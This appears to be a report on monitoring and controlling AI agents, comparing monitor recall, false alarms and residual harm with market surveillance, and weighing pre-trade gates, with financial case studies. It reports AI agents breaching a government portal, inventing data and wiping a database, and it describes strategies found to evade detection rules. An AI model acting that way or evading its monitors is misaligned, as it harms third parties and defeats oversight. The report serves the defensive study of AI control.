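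One scheme divides monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, provides reliable service, is understandable to people, is secure against attack and misuse, obeys the rules, and is good for society. The Medicare breach is hard to place in this scheme because the security category covers attacks on the AI system, whereas in this case the AI system attacked somebody else.

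Some gaps are technical. Developers struggle to notice *drift* (a gradual change in a system's behaviour or inputs), to keep complete logs when a system runs across many machines, and to recognise deceptive behaviour. Other gaps are organisational. Companies share too little information about incidents, have trouble hiring people with the right skills, and may have weak incentives to look for problems. Experts also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor systems, how often, and how far people should check the results of automated monitors.

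The report records what experts find difficult and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Its workshops took place more than a year before the Medicare breach, and both agents and monitors have improved a great deal since then. But OpenAI later confirmed at least one of the complaints when it said, in its statement on the wiki posts, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, developers can't easily learn from each other's incidents, and nobody can compare two companies' monitors by counting what each has found.

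### How well the comparison with markets holds up

AI monitors can often read the agent's reasoning, which gives them a large advantage over market surveillance. Investigators who suspect a trader of manipulating a closing price may need a recorded phone call to prove it. A monitor that can read a trading agent's reasoning could look for similar evidence of intent in every session, and could distinguish an honest purchase from a manipulative one even if the orders were identical. This works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing, and Tarre notes that future models may be harder to inspect. A broker that rents the model from another company may also see less of the reasoning than the developer does.

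A developer also has the agent's whole record in one place, while a market manipulator can split trades between brokers. But that record would show that the agent sent a command to a website, and perhaps not what the command did to the server or whether the site's owner had given permission. Services Australia had its own records and a round-the-clock security centre, and it still learned of the breach from OpenAI. Complaints are one of the main ways market authorities find violations that their alerts miss, but if neither the developer nor the victim notices an AI incident, there may be nobody to complain.

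In principle, an AI monitor can stop an action before it does harm. This is probably its biggest difference from market surveillance software, which usually examines trades that have already taken place. OpenAI's March 2026 system was closer to market surveillance, because it reviewed sessions after they ended and could not yet stop actions.

Monitoring can help even when an agent acts too fast to be stopped. The agent that entered the Medicare portal seems to have needed no more than about an hour, so a 30-minute review would probably have come too late to prevent the breach. But with such a review, OpenAI could have learned about the vulnerable website 54 days sooner and checked whether other agents were doing the same thing. Regulators have had to deal with trading algorithms, which are even faster, for many years.

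The number of runs alone is not much of an obstacle either. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, while FINRA processes hundreds of billions of market events every day. But a market event is usually a short entry in a standard format, such as an order or a cancellation. An agent's session can contain hundreds of commands and long passages of reasoning, and a monitor may have to analyze all of it to tell whether one command was out of place. When copies of one model repeat a flaw in thousands of sessions, the monitor has many chances to catch it, but far more harm can occur before the first alert.

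The variety of misconduct is a more serious problem. Market surveillance covers a limited set of abuses that regulators have studied for decades. OpenAI's cases from a single summer include a break-in at a government website, thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki and invented data. Nobody could write a separate alert for each in advance. A language model can do better than a price alert here, because it can compare an agent's conduct with the user's request and flag behavior that no rule mentions. But recall on planted violations can't measure how reliably it does this for misconduct unlike anything in its tests.

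OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 was also less independent than market surveillance. An exchange or a regulator usually watches other people's trades, and even brokers that review their own staff answer to FINRA. OpenAI built the agents, ran the monitor, judged how serious each case was and decided when to tell the public. A company in that position can fix problems quickly, without negotiating access to the records. It also has a commercial reason to interpret ambiguous cases leniently, so the wiki researchers' discovery matters more than the harm those posts did.

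AI monitoring could therefore become much better than market surveillance, mainly because monitors can read an AI's reasoning and block its actions, but it may not be better yet. The market studies found catch rates ranging from about one case in four to fewer than one in a hundred. OpenAI's disclosures about its coding agents and the 2026 incidents don't rule out any rate in that range or above it.

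### What an estimate of missed violations would need

The most direct way to find out what a monitor misses is to have people read a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. This works well if violations are common, but they need to read a huge number of sessions if violations are rare.

Suppose a monitor scans 20 million sessions and flags 1,000. Staff check all 1,000 and confirm 400 violations. The developer then ranks the unflagged sessions by the monitor's suspicion score, and reviewers read 1,000 of the 100,000 most suspicious and 3,000 of the rest.

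| Group of sessions | Sessions in group | Sessions read | Violations found | Estimated violations in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged, most suspicious | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| All others | 19,899,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 to about 20,000 |

The last figure follows from a statistical rule of thumb. If auditors find nothing in *n* randomly chosen sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 20,000 of the nearly 20 million sessions. The monitor's recall could therefore be anywhere from 2% (400 out of 20,900) to 44% (400 out of 900), even before we allow for chance in the middle row. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the largest group, in which the auditors found nothing.

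To reduce the upper limit for the last group from 20,000 violations to 500, people would have to read about 120,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. A large developer could afford this for a product that might do serious harm, but probably not for every new version. Auditing with another AI model would cost less, but that model could miss the same violations that the monitor misses.

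Human auditors miss violations too, so the developer should plant some known violations in the sample and count how many the auditors find. If they find half of them, the number of real violations is likely to be about twice what they report, assuming these are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The developer would also have to write down what counts as a violation before the audit starts, or cases like the Victorian survey data could change the result.

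Such an audit would be easier for the trading agent than for a general assistant. Most of the agent's sessions concern orders, a violation has a legal definition, and the auditors can ignore sessions in which the agent cancelled nothing. Ignoring those sessions would not lower recall for spoofing, and it could greatly shrink the largest group in the table.

Another way to estimate the share of violations that monitoring catches is to use a burst of closer scrutiny, like the one that followed the collapse of Arthur Andersen. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach was such a burst, because it looked more closely at runs that had already happened. Suppose that the review found 30 serious violations in a set of runs, and that routine monitoring had flagged 6 of them at the time. Routine monitoring would then have caught at most about a fifth of the serious violations in those runs, since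 the review surely missed some. An actual estimate would require the number of serious violations the review found, rather than the number of published cases, along with which of those violations had already triggered an alert and which runs had been under routine monitoring.

Developers could also use detection-controlled estimation, under much better conditions than economists had, because they can create a variable that affects only detection. They would do this by randomly assigning some sessions to a stronger monitor without telling the agents which ones. The agents would misbehave equally often in both groups, so any difference in confirmed violations would come from the monitors. If the stronger monitor found 50 violations and the standard one found 20 in the same number of sessions, the standard monitor would be catching at most about 40% of violations. Developers still wouldn't know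 how many violations both monitors missed.

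## How much harm remains after an alert

A developer that knows its monitor's recall exactly still doesn't know how much harm the monitor prevents, because an alert helps only if somebody responds before the damage occurs or can repair it afterwards.

### A formula for residual harm

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability that a query fails. Multiplying again by the average harm per failure gives the harm to expect without monitoring. A rough way to estimate the residual harm is to subtract what monitoring averts:

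residual harm = *N* × *v* × *h* × [1 − *c* × *r* × (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *u*)]

Here *N* is the number of actions the system takes, *v* is the share of them that are violations, and *h* is the average harm per violation if nobody intervenes. Coverage, *c*, is the share of violations that reach the monitor, and recall, *r*, is the share of those that it flags. The response to a flagged violation comes in time with probability *t*. If it comes too late, people can still undo a share *u* of the harm. The formula is a simplification for comparing these factors, not an established standard.

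Suppose all copies of the trading agent together take 10 million actions a day, one action in 100,000 is a violation, and each violation costs other traders $1,000. Without monitoring, the harm is $100,000 a day. With a monitor that has 99.9% coverage, like the one OpenAI reported for its coding agents, and 90% recall, the harm averted depends on what happens after an alert. If the response comes in time for 20% of the flagged violations and people can undo half of the harm from the rest, monitoring averts 0.999 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 54%, of the harm. If people can't undo any of the harm from the violations caught too late, monitoring averts only about 18%, and about $82,000 a day remains. Spoofing is probably closer to the second case, because the developer would have to find and repay everyone who traded at a false price.

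The formula treats the factors as independent, which can be badly wrong. If 90 violations cost $1,000 each, ten cost $100,000 each, and the monitor catches only the 90 smaller ones, its recall is 90%, but those violations account for only 8% of the harm. The formula also assumes that a timely response prevents all the harm from a violation and causes none of its own.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out the benefits of monitoring that come from deterrence and repairs. If an alert leads the developer to fix the agent, *v* falls for every later action. This may be the most valuable effect of monitoring, and its value depends on how many violations happen before the fix.

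### Which factor matters most

The table changes one factor at a time in the trading example and shows the harm that remains each day.

| Change | If people can undo half of late-caught harm | If they can undo none |
|---|---|---|
| None | $46,000 | $82,000 |
| Coverage rises from 99.9% to 100% | $46,000 | $82,000 |
| Recall rises from 90% to 100% | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Timely responses rise from 20% to 60% | $28,000 | $46,000 |
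| All responses are timely | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The violation rate halves | $23,000 | $41,000 |
| The violation rate falls by 90% | $5,000 | $8,000 |

When harm is irreversible, the averted share is *c* × *r* × *t*, so raising the smallest factor by a given amount averts the most harm. In this example, ten more percentage points of timely responses would avert another 9% of the harm, while ten more points of recall would avert only another 2%. The developer should therefore pay for faster responses before a better classifier. If responses were fast and recall were poor, it should improve the classifier first.

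Even if every response were timely, a tenth of the harm would remain, because the monitor misses a tenth of the violations. A redesign has no such limit, since halving the violation rate halves the residual harm however good or bad the monitoring is. A redesign may cost far more than a faster response, but the formula does not include cost.

### One true alert in 112

A monitor with high recall can raise so many false alarms that nobody can act on the true ones. Suppose the monitor in the trading example has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On a day with 10 million actions, it catches 90 of the 100 violations but also flags about 10,000 harmless actions, so only one alert in 112 is true. At ten minutes per alert, reviewers would spend almost 1,700 hours a day, or about 19 hours for each violation they found.

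Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more violations than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a test of a detector in which 87% of the runs were failures. The detector had 63% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and nearly all of its flags were correct. At the same rates, only 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed.

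A developer can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity determines the false alarm rate a monitor can have. If the trading agent's developer can review 1,000 alerts a day, the rate can't be much above 0.01%. At the threshold needed for that rate, recall might be 60% instead of 90%, and the formula should use the lower figure. Some monitors can't get the rate that low. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

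Reviewers also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of true alerts and dismiss 70–80% of false ones. Such analysts would treat 2,000 to 3,000 of the 10,000 false alarms as real. They would also dismiss some true alerts, which would reduce effective recall from 90% to about 80% and averted harm from 54% to between 46% and 49%.

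Those figures describe people working under time pressure, but reviewers may also stop using the alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes health-data reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day, abandoned them, and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

Developers can sometimes avoid these problems. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised a moderate-level alert in at most about one session in 20,000. If the trading monitor had a false alarm rate that low and kept its 90% recall, about one alert in seven would be true, and the developer would have to review fewer than 600 a day. Alternatively, a second, more careful model could screen the trading monitor's original alerts before people see them. If it passed 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 of the remaining 181 alerts would be true. But this works only if the second model can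 recognise the first one's false alarms, and the screening lowers recall to 81%.

### How much happens before anyone acts

A single caught violation may look like an accident, so a developer might wait for several before withdrawing or repairing the agent. If it waits for five, the expected number of violations by then is five divided by the catch rate. That is about 36 violations at a catch rate of 14%, the lower estimate for insider trading before mergers, and about 1,400 at 0.35%, close to the estimate for manipulated closing prices.

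These are averages, and the actual numbers can be much higher. At the 14% rate, there is a one-in-ten chance that more than 55 violations will happen before the fifth catch. At the 0.35% rate, there is the same chance of more than about 2,300. The calculation assumes that each violation has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others. If the monitor cannot detect a whole class of violations, the developer may never catch five of that class.

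With 100 violations a day, the trading agent would reach 36 in about nine hours and 1,400 in two weeks. If the developer then takes ten days to investigate and deploy a repair, the agent will commit another 1,000 violations unless the developer suspends it first. At the higher catch rate, nearly all of the harm would come from this delay, so the developer would reduce harm much more by acting faster than by improving the monitor.

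The developer could also act on the first violation it catches, which would cut the expected number of violations to about seven at the 14% rate and 286 at the 0.35% rate. But when only one alert in 112 is true, suspending the product at every alert would shut it down all day, so somebody would have to confirm the violation first.

The case for monitoring is good when harms are small and frequent. A monitor with 90% recall would catch five violations after five or six had happened, and a repair could then prevent thousands more. The case is much weaker when one violation is enough to cause a disaster.

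### What a clean record proves

For rare, severe harms, the developer might rely on a long record without incidents. The 3/*n* limit from the audit example, known as the *rule of three*, applies to such a record too. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of *n* harmless uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one use in a million, a developer needs three million independent, harmless uses.

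*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 120 in 1,000.

AI safety tests have the same limitation. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model which gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still give a harmful answer to one prompt in every 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time.

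Three million uses may not be enough in practice, because many of them will resemble each other, and nearly identical requests provide much less evidence than varied ones. In an example from Kaur, prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation within each group, and the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. At that ratio, the developer would need about ten million uses.

A clean record also depends on somebody being able to see the harm. If monitoring detects only half of the violations, three million uses without a detected violation show only that the true rate is below two in a million. If it detects 14%, the developer would need about 21 million such uses to show that the rate is below one in a million. Even at a rate of one in a million, a product that takes 10 million actions a day would cause harm ten times a day on average.

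Repeated attempts create a further problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where testers try each step ten times and the agent fails every time. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before the test no longer shows, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

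Testers can learn more from each trial by looking for failures deliberately. Kaur shows that one expert campaign could provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts if it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. These percentages are illustrative, and developers would have to measure the real ones on models they already know to be unsafe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a continuous measure of risk in a small test to the much larger number of queries in real use. Either approach could make it feasible to support a safety claim before release, but both need assumptions that the rule of three avoids.

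### When harm is faster than the response

The value of *t* depends on how fast the harm happens compared with the monitoring. Suppose a monitor checks every *T* minutes, the harm is complete *d* minutes after a violation begins, and people need *s* minutes to respond once a check detects the violation. If the violation begins at a random moment between checks, the chance of stopping it in time is (*d* − *s*)/*T*, limited to the range 0 to 1.

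If a monitor checks every 30 minutes, the harm takes ten minutes and the response takes four, a check must fall within the first six minutes for the response to finish before the harm does. The chance of that is 6/30, or 20%. Checking every five minutes would raise it to 100%. But if the harm takes only three minutes, the chance is zero however often the monitor checks, because the response takes longer than the harm.

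Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that periodic monitoring can't protect against a failure that happens arbitrarily soon before an irreversible action. In that case, *t* and *u* in the formula are both zero, so the monitor averts none of the harm from that violation, even with perfect coverage and recall.

Some AI monitors catch most violations early. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 216 simulated sessions with coding agents, half of which contained a violation such as stealing data or deleting files. The monitors examined each step before the agent carried it out. The best one, which used the language model GPT-4.1-mini, caught 95% of the violations, and 89% of those alerts came within three steps of the first bad step. It therefore caught about 85% of all violations early.

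A monitor that searched for 847 suspicious patterns had a recall of 86%, but its alerts were timed no better than chance. Most came before the agent had done anything wrong. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for such alerts, although stopping the agent at that point would still have prevented the violation. More seriously, the monitor also flagged 78% of the harmless sessions.

The best monitor flagged 5.6% of harmless sessions. If one real session in 100,000 contained a violation, only about one alert in 5,900 would be correct. Newer models can probably do better, but a monitor that must judge every step immediately has less time and less context than one that reviews a finished session.

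Three steps can also be too many. *StepShield* cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a start-up's production database during what should have been a routine task. A single command can do that, so the alert has to come before the command runs unless the company has a recent backup. With a recent backup, *u* is close to 1 and a late alert is good enough.

Stopping the system can cause harm too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, if a developer halts a trading agent after it buys shares but before it makes a second trade to protect the customer from a fall in their price, the customer is left with that risk. The person who receives an alert therefore needs the knowledge and authority to stop the system safely.

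### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software error cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The firm's trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes what happened.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped this function once it had filled the customer's order, and didn't test the function again. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function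 ran and sent orders to the market without stopping.

The router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

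This was an accident rather than market abuse, but it is a good test of monitoring because senior staff noticed large positions building up almost immediately after the market opened. Their main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were in an account that Knight used for several purposes, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. One attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

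The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The actual loss in each minute is unknown because it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, but a response after five minutes would surely have saved most of the money.

The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if its monitoring had included emails that its systems sent staff that morning. The systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error involving the old function, starting at 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

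The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. After the market opened, Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would already have been over the limit by the time an alert reached staff. A gate in the router could have rejected the next order.

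## Limits built in before release: what they stop and what they cost

Safety engineers remove a hazard if they can. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the people it could hurt, and rely on warnings only for the danger that is left. ISO 12100, the international standard on safe machinery design, sets out this order. ISO 14971 sets out a similar order for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act does so for high-risk AI systems. The maker of a food processor, for instance, could choose a blade too blunt to cut a finger, fit a lid that stops the motor when someone opens it, or print a warning in the manual.

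The order depends on how much has to go right later. A blunt blade stays blunt even when the cook is tired. The switch in the lid has to work every time, but it can wear out or an impatient cook can tape it down. A warning helps only if the cook notices it, understands it and acts on it in time.

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz applied this reasoning to chemical plants in the 1970s, after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. The plant had held tonnes of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Designers usually accepted such large stocks and added valves and alarms to control them. Kletz urged designers to use less of the dangerous material, or a safer one, because "what you don't have, can't leak". This approach became known as *inherently safer design*.

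For the trading agent, withholding permission to cancel orders would come close to removing the hazard, and a gate would act as a guard. Engineers would rank a runtime monitor that alerts staff last because, like a warning, it depends on somebody reading the alert and responding. But they rank measures by reliability, not by drawbacks such as the loss of a useful function, so a developer may have good reasons to keep the function and add a gate. Engineers also combine measures, using warnings for the danger that remains after design and guards.

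### Checks before an order reaches the market

Until 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains the danger with an example. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

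The SEC concluded that controls must work before a trade to be adequate. Its Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. The limits must cover each customer's total as well as single orders, and SEC staff add in their summary that brokers should also reject duplicate orders and check orders over short periods. With few exceptions, the broker must control the limits itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight Capital's $460 million loss came about a year after brokers had to comply, so requiring controls by law doesn't guarantee that they work.

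The EU has similar requirements under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and to limit how many messages they send. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* places a similar duty on trading venues, so a mistaken order must pass both the firm's checks and the venue's.

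EU firms must also watch their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds. In five seconds, the faulty program in the SEC's example would have sent 5,000 orders worth $30 million.

The rules rely much less on gates to prevent manipulation. In the EU, alerts from firms' surveillance systems may arrive as late as the next trading day. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends reviewing trades afterward for manipulative patterns. A computer can detect an oversized order from that order alone, but whether an order is spoofing depends on what the trader does next. Both jurisdictions therefore use gates mainly for harm that is visible in advance and leave most manipulation to surveillance, which misses much of it.

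### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A *hard block* cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A *soft block* only displayed a warning, which the trader could dismiss. The basket of 349 orders produced 711 hard-block and soft-block messages in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

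| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | $248 billion |
| Dismissible warnings stopped | $0 |
| Trading system rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
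| Citigroup actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion because its trading algorithm spread the orders over the day and the trader cancelled them after about 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

Monitoring did almost nothing. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Staff there were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator that oversees the safety of large financial firms, adds that another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email, but only about 20 minutes after the trader had found and cancelled the mistake.

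A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022, but the firm did not install it in London until 11 days after the error. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls between 2018 and 2022.

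The hard blocks worked better than the warnings that morning, but they were set too high. They allowed single orders of up to $2 billion, 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had intended. Citigroup later lowered that limit to $250 million.

We can't judge from one accident how often warnings work, because regulators don't write notices about traders who read a warning and cancelled the order. Warnings also cover mistakes too small to trigger a hard block. If the trader had entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the $4 billion limit on the basket would not have stopped the order.

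### Closing auctions

A closing price is easiest to manipulate when the day's last trade sets it, because a small purchase in the final seconds may be enough. The managers at RT Capital spent only about $1,200 on their purchase. In a *closing auction*, the exchange collects buy and sell orders for a while and then executes as many as it can at a single price. A manipulator has to outweigh everyone else's orders at once, which usually takes much more money. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš mention such auctions as one way to make closing prices more robust.

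A large enough order can still move an auction price. In May 2018, according to the PRA, Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the close to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and got one of them, for 2 million shares, into the auction. They didn't notice until later that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase order, equal to about 85% of the shares that normally traded in a day, accidentally pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

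The Toronto Stock Exchange began to introduce closing auctions in March 2004. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found no prosecuted manipulation of closing prices there afterwards, but this is very weak evidence that the auctions prevented manipulation. If authorities prosecute 0.3% of manipulated closing prices and each instance is independent, there is a 5% chance of seeing no prosecutions after 1,000 manipulations. Since prosecutors tend to charge many instances together, even more manipulation could occur without a prosecution.

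Another problem is that cases take years to reach court, so the sample contains no manipulation after 2005 on any of the four exchanges, including those without such auctions.

Prices would provide better evidence than prosecutions. Toronto introduced the auctions for different stocks at different times, so a researcher could check whether suspicious price jumps at the close became rarer in stocks that had the auctions than in stocks that did not yet have them.

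### What gates cost an AI trader

*TradeGauntlet* measured the benefits and drawbacks of gates on AI traders. It ran two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, through 1,680 simulated 12-minute trading sessions. Every minute, the model received the current orders and a record of its own trades, then chose an action. In some sessions it had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply, and in others it had to act as a market maker.

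Neither model triggered an alert when it was only buying. As a market maker, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without gates. Deliberate self-trading is a form of manipulation because it makes a stock look busier than it is. Sonnet had been given a legitimate task, and its self-trades happened when a new order crossed one of its own earlier quotes. Haiku traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions.

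The gates rejected any order that would trade with another of the model's own orders. They also limited the size of each order, the number of prices at which the model could quote, and the total quantity it could offer to buy or sell. With these gates, Sonnet never traded with itself in 60 sessions. But its two-sided fills (the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold) fell by about 15%.

Most of that cost probably had little to do with self-trading. Of the gates' 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on the number of prices and only 16 from the rule against self-trading. A developer worried only about self-trading could try keeping just that rule, though *TradeGauntlet* didn't test this.

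A one-sentence reminder about good conduct had smaller drawbacks but was less reliable. Like any warning, it works only if the model follows it. It reduced Sonnet's self-trading from 10 sessions in 30 to 2, with no clear loss of fills. Haiku, which already rarely traded with itself, filled fewer orders and showed no detectable improvement.

### Why zero alerts do not show compliance

With the gates on, the self-trading detector could not have raised an alert whatever Sonnet tried, because the gates stopped every order that would have triggered it. The 16 rejected orders are better evidence of Sonnet's behaviour than the zero alerts. A developer should therefore record what an agent attempts as well as what gets past the gates.

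The same thing can happen with order sizes. In *TradeGauntlet*, one gate limits an account's total orders on one side of the market to twice the quantity normally on offer at the best price. A detector raises an alert only when an account's orders reach three times that quantity. As long as the gate works, no account can reach the alert threshold, whether the trader is honest or manipulative.

Zero alerts can also mean that the detector is checking the wrong thing. One test program displayed six orders of 10 lots each (a lot is a standard quantity), traded on the other side of the market, and then cancelled whatever remained of the six orders. The rules that checked individual orders and the number of prices raised no alerts in 40 sessions. A rule that added the orders together flagged all 40, though the trading was identical.

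A search program then looked for strategies that would benefit from moving prices without triggering any of these rules. In one simulated market, the strategy it found kept about 81% of the original program's benefit and triggered no alerts in 100 new sessions. The strategy placed one large order near the best price, then cancelled it before placing another further away. When it traded, its only remaining order was too far from the best price for the rules to count. These strategies still lost money overall because of trading costs, so the result shows how easy the rules were to evade, not that evading them was profitable.

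*TradeGauntlet* also trained a detector on examples of manipulative and legitimate trading. The detector flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the strategies the search had found, but also 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. It flagged none of 400 sessions by other legitimate traders. If used as a gate, it would interrupt that market maker in about one session in seven.

Even the perfect score on the evasive strategies is less impressive than it sounds, because the detector had trained on strategies of the same general type. It relied most on how traders completed their trades. All the evasive strategies used orders that executed immediately, while the legitimate strategies mostly waited for others to trade with them, so a manipulator who also waited might escape detection.

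### One false headline and 400 agents

Limits on individual agents can also prevent harm that no single agent would cause alone. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which introduces the FARSIGHT framework for assessing trading agents, tested how three language models reacted to an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating a company's accounts. The DeepSeek and Google models sold in every case, and the OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

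The study then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved like these models. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, it lowered the price by nearly 10% on average and by at least 5%, the threshold for a crash, in every run. A program that sold 120,000 shares, the 400 agents' combined holding, over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more because they sold within a single four-minute cycle.

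US exchanges pause trading when a price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 simulated runs with the headline and either 200 or 400 agents, this pause never started. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, and the average fell along with the price.

Limits outside the models worked much better. One automatically froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Another capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. With the freeze, the average fall was 1.1%, and with both limits there were no crashes. When agents also had to wait for another source to confirm the headline, the fall was 0.1%, the same as without agents.

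The details of a limit can matter a great deal. The 3% limit stopped an agent from trading but left it holding its shares. With a conventional stop-loss instead, which sells the shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. A stop-loss looks prudent for one investor, but when every agent used it, each sale lowered the price and triggered more sales.

The simulation leaves out much of a real market and represents a thinly traded stock. It would take about 3,000 agents to cause a similar crash in a stock ten times as easy to trade. The agents also all ran on the same four-minute cycle. When their cycles ranged from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Varying the agents' timing is closer to removing the hazard than to guarding against it, and it would take little effort.

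### Equivalent limits for other AI products

Other industries have similar limits for people, and many would work for AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points to hospital systems that block doses outside a safe range, payment services that limit transactions, and software teams that give each person only the access they need. The table gives examples for AI products.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
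|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent that analyses company records can read them but not change them | The agent reveals confidential records |
| Spending cap | A shopping agent can spend at most $200 a day | The agent makes many small bad purchases |
| Removed capability | An email assistant can draft messages but has no tool for sending them | A person sends a bad draft without reading it |
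| Sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) | A coding agent can test programs but can't reach the rest of the computer | The agent finds a flaw in the isolation |
| Approval by a person | An agent must ask before it deletes a database | The person approves without checking, like the Citigroup trader |

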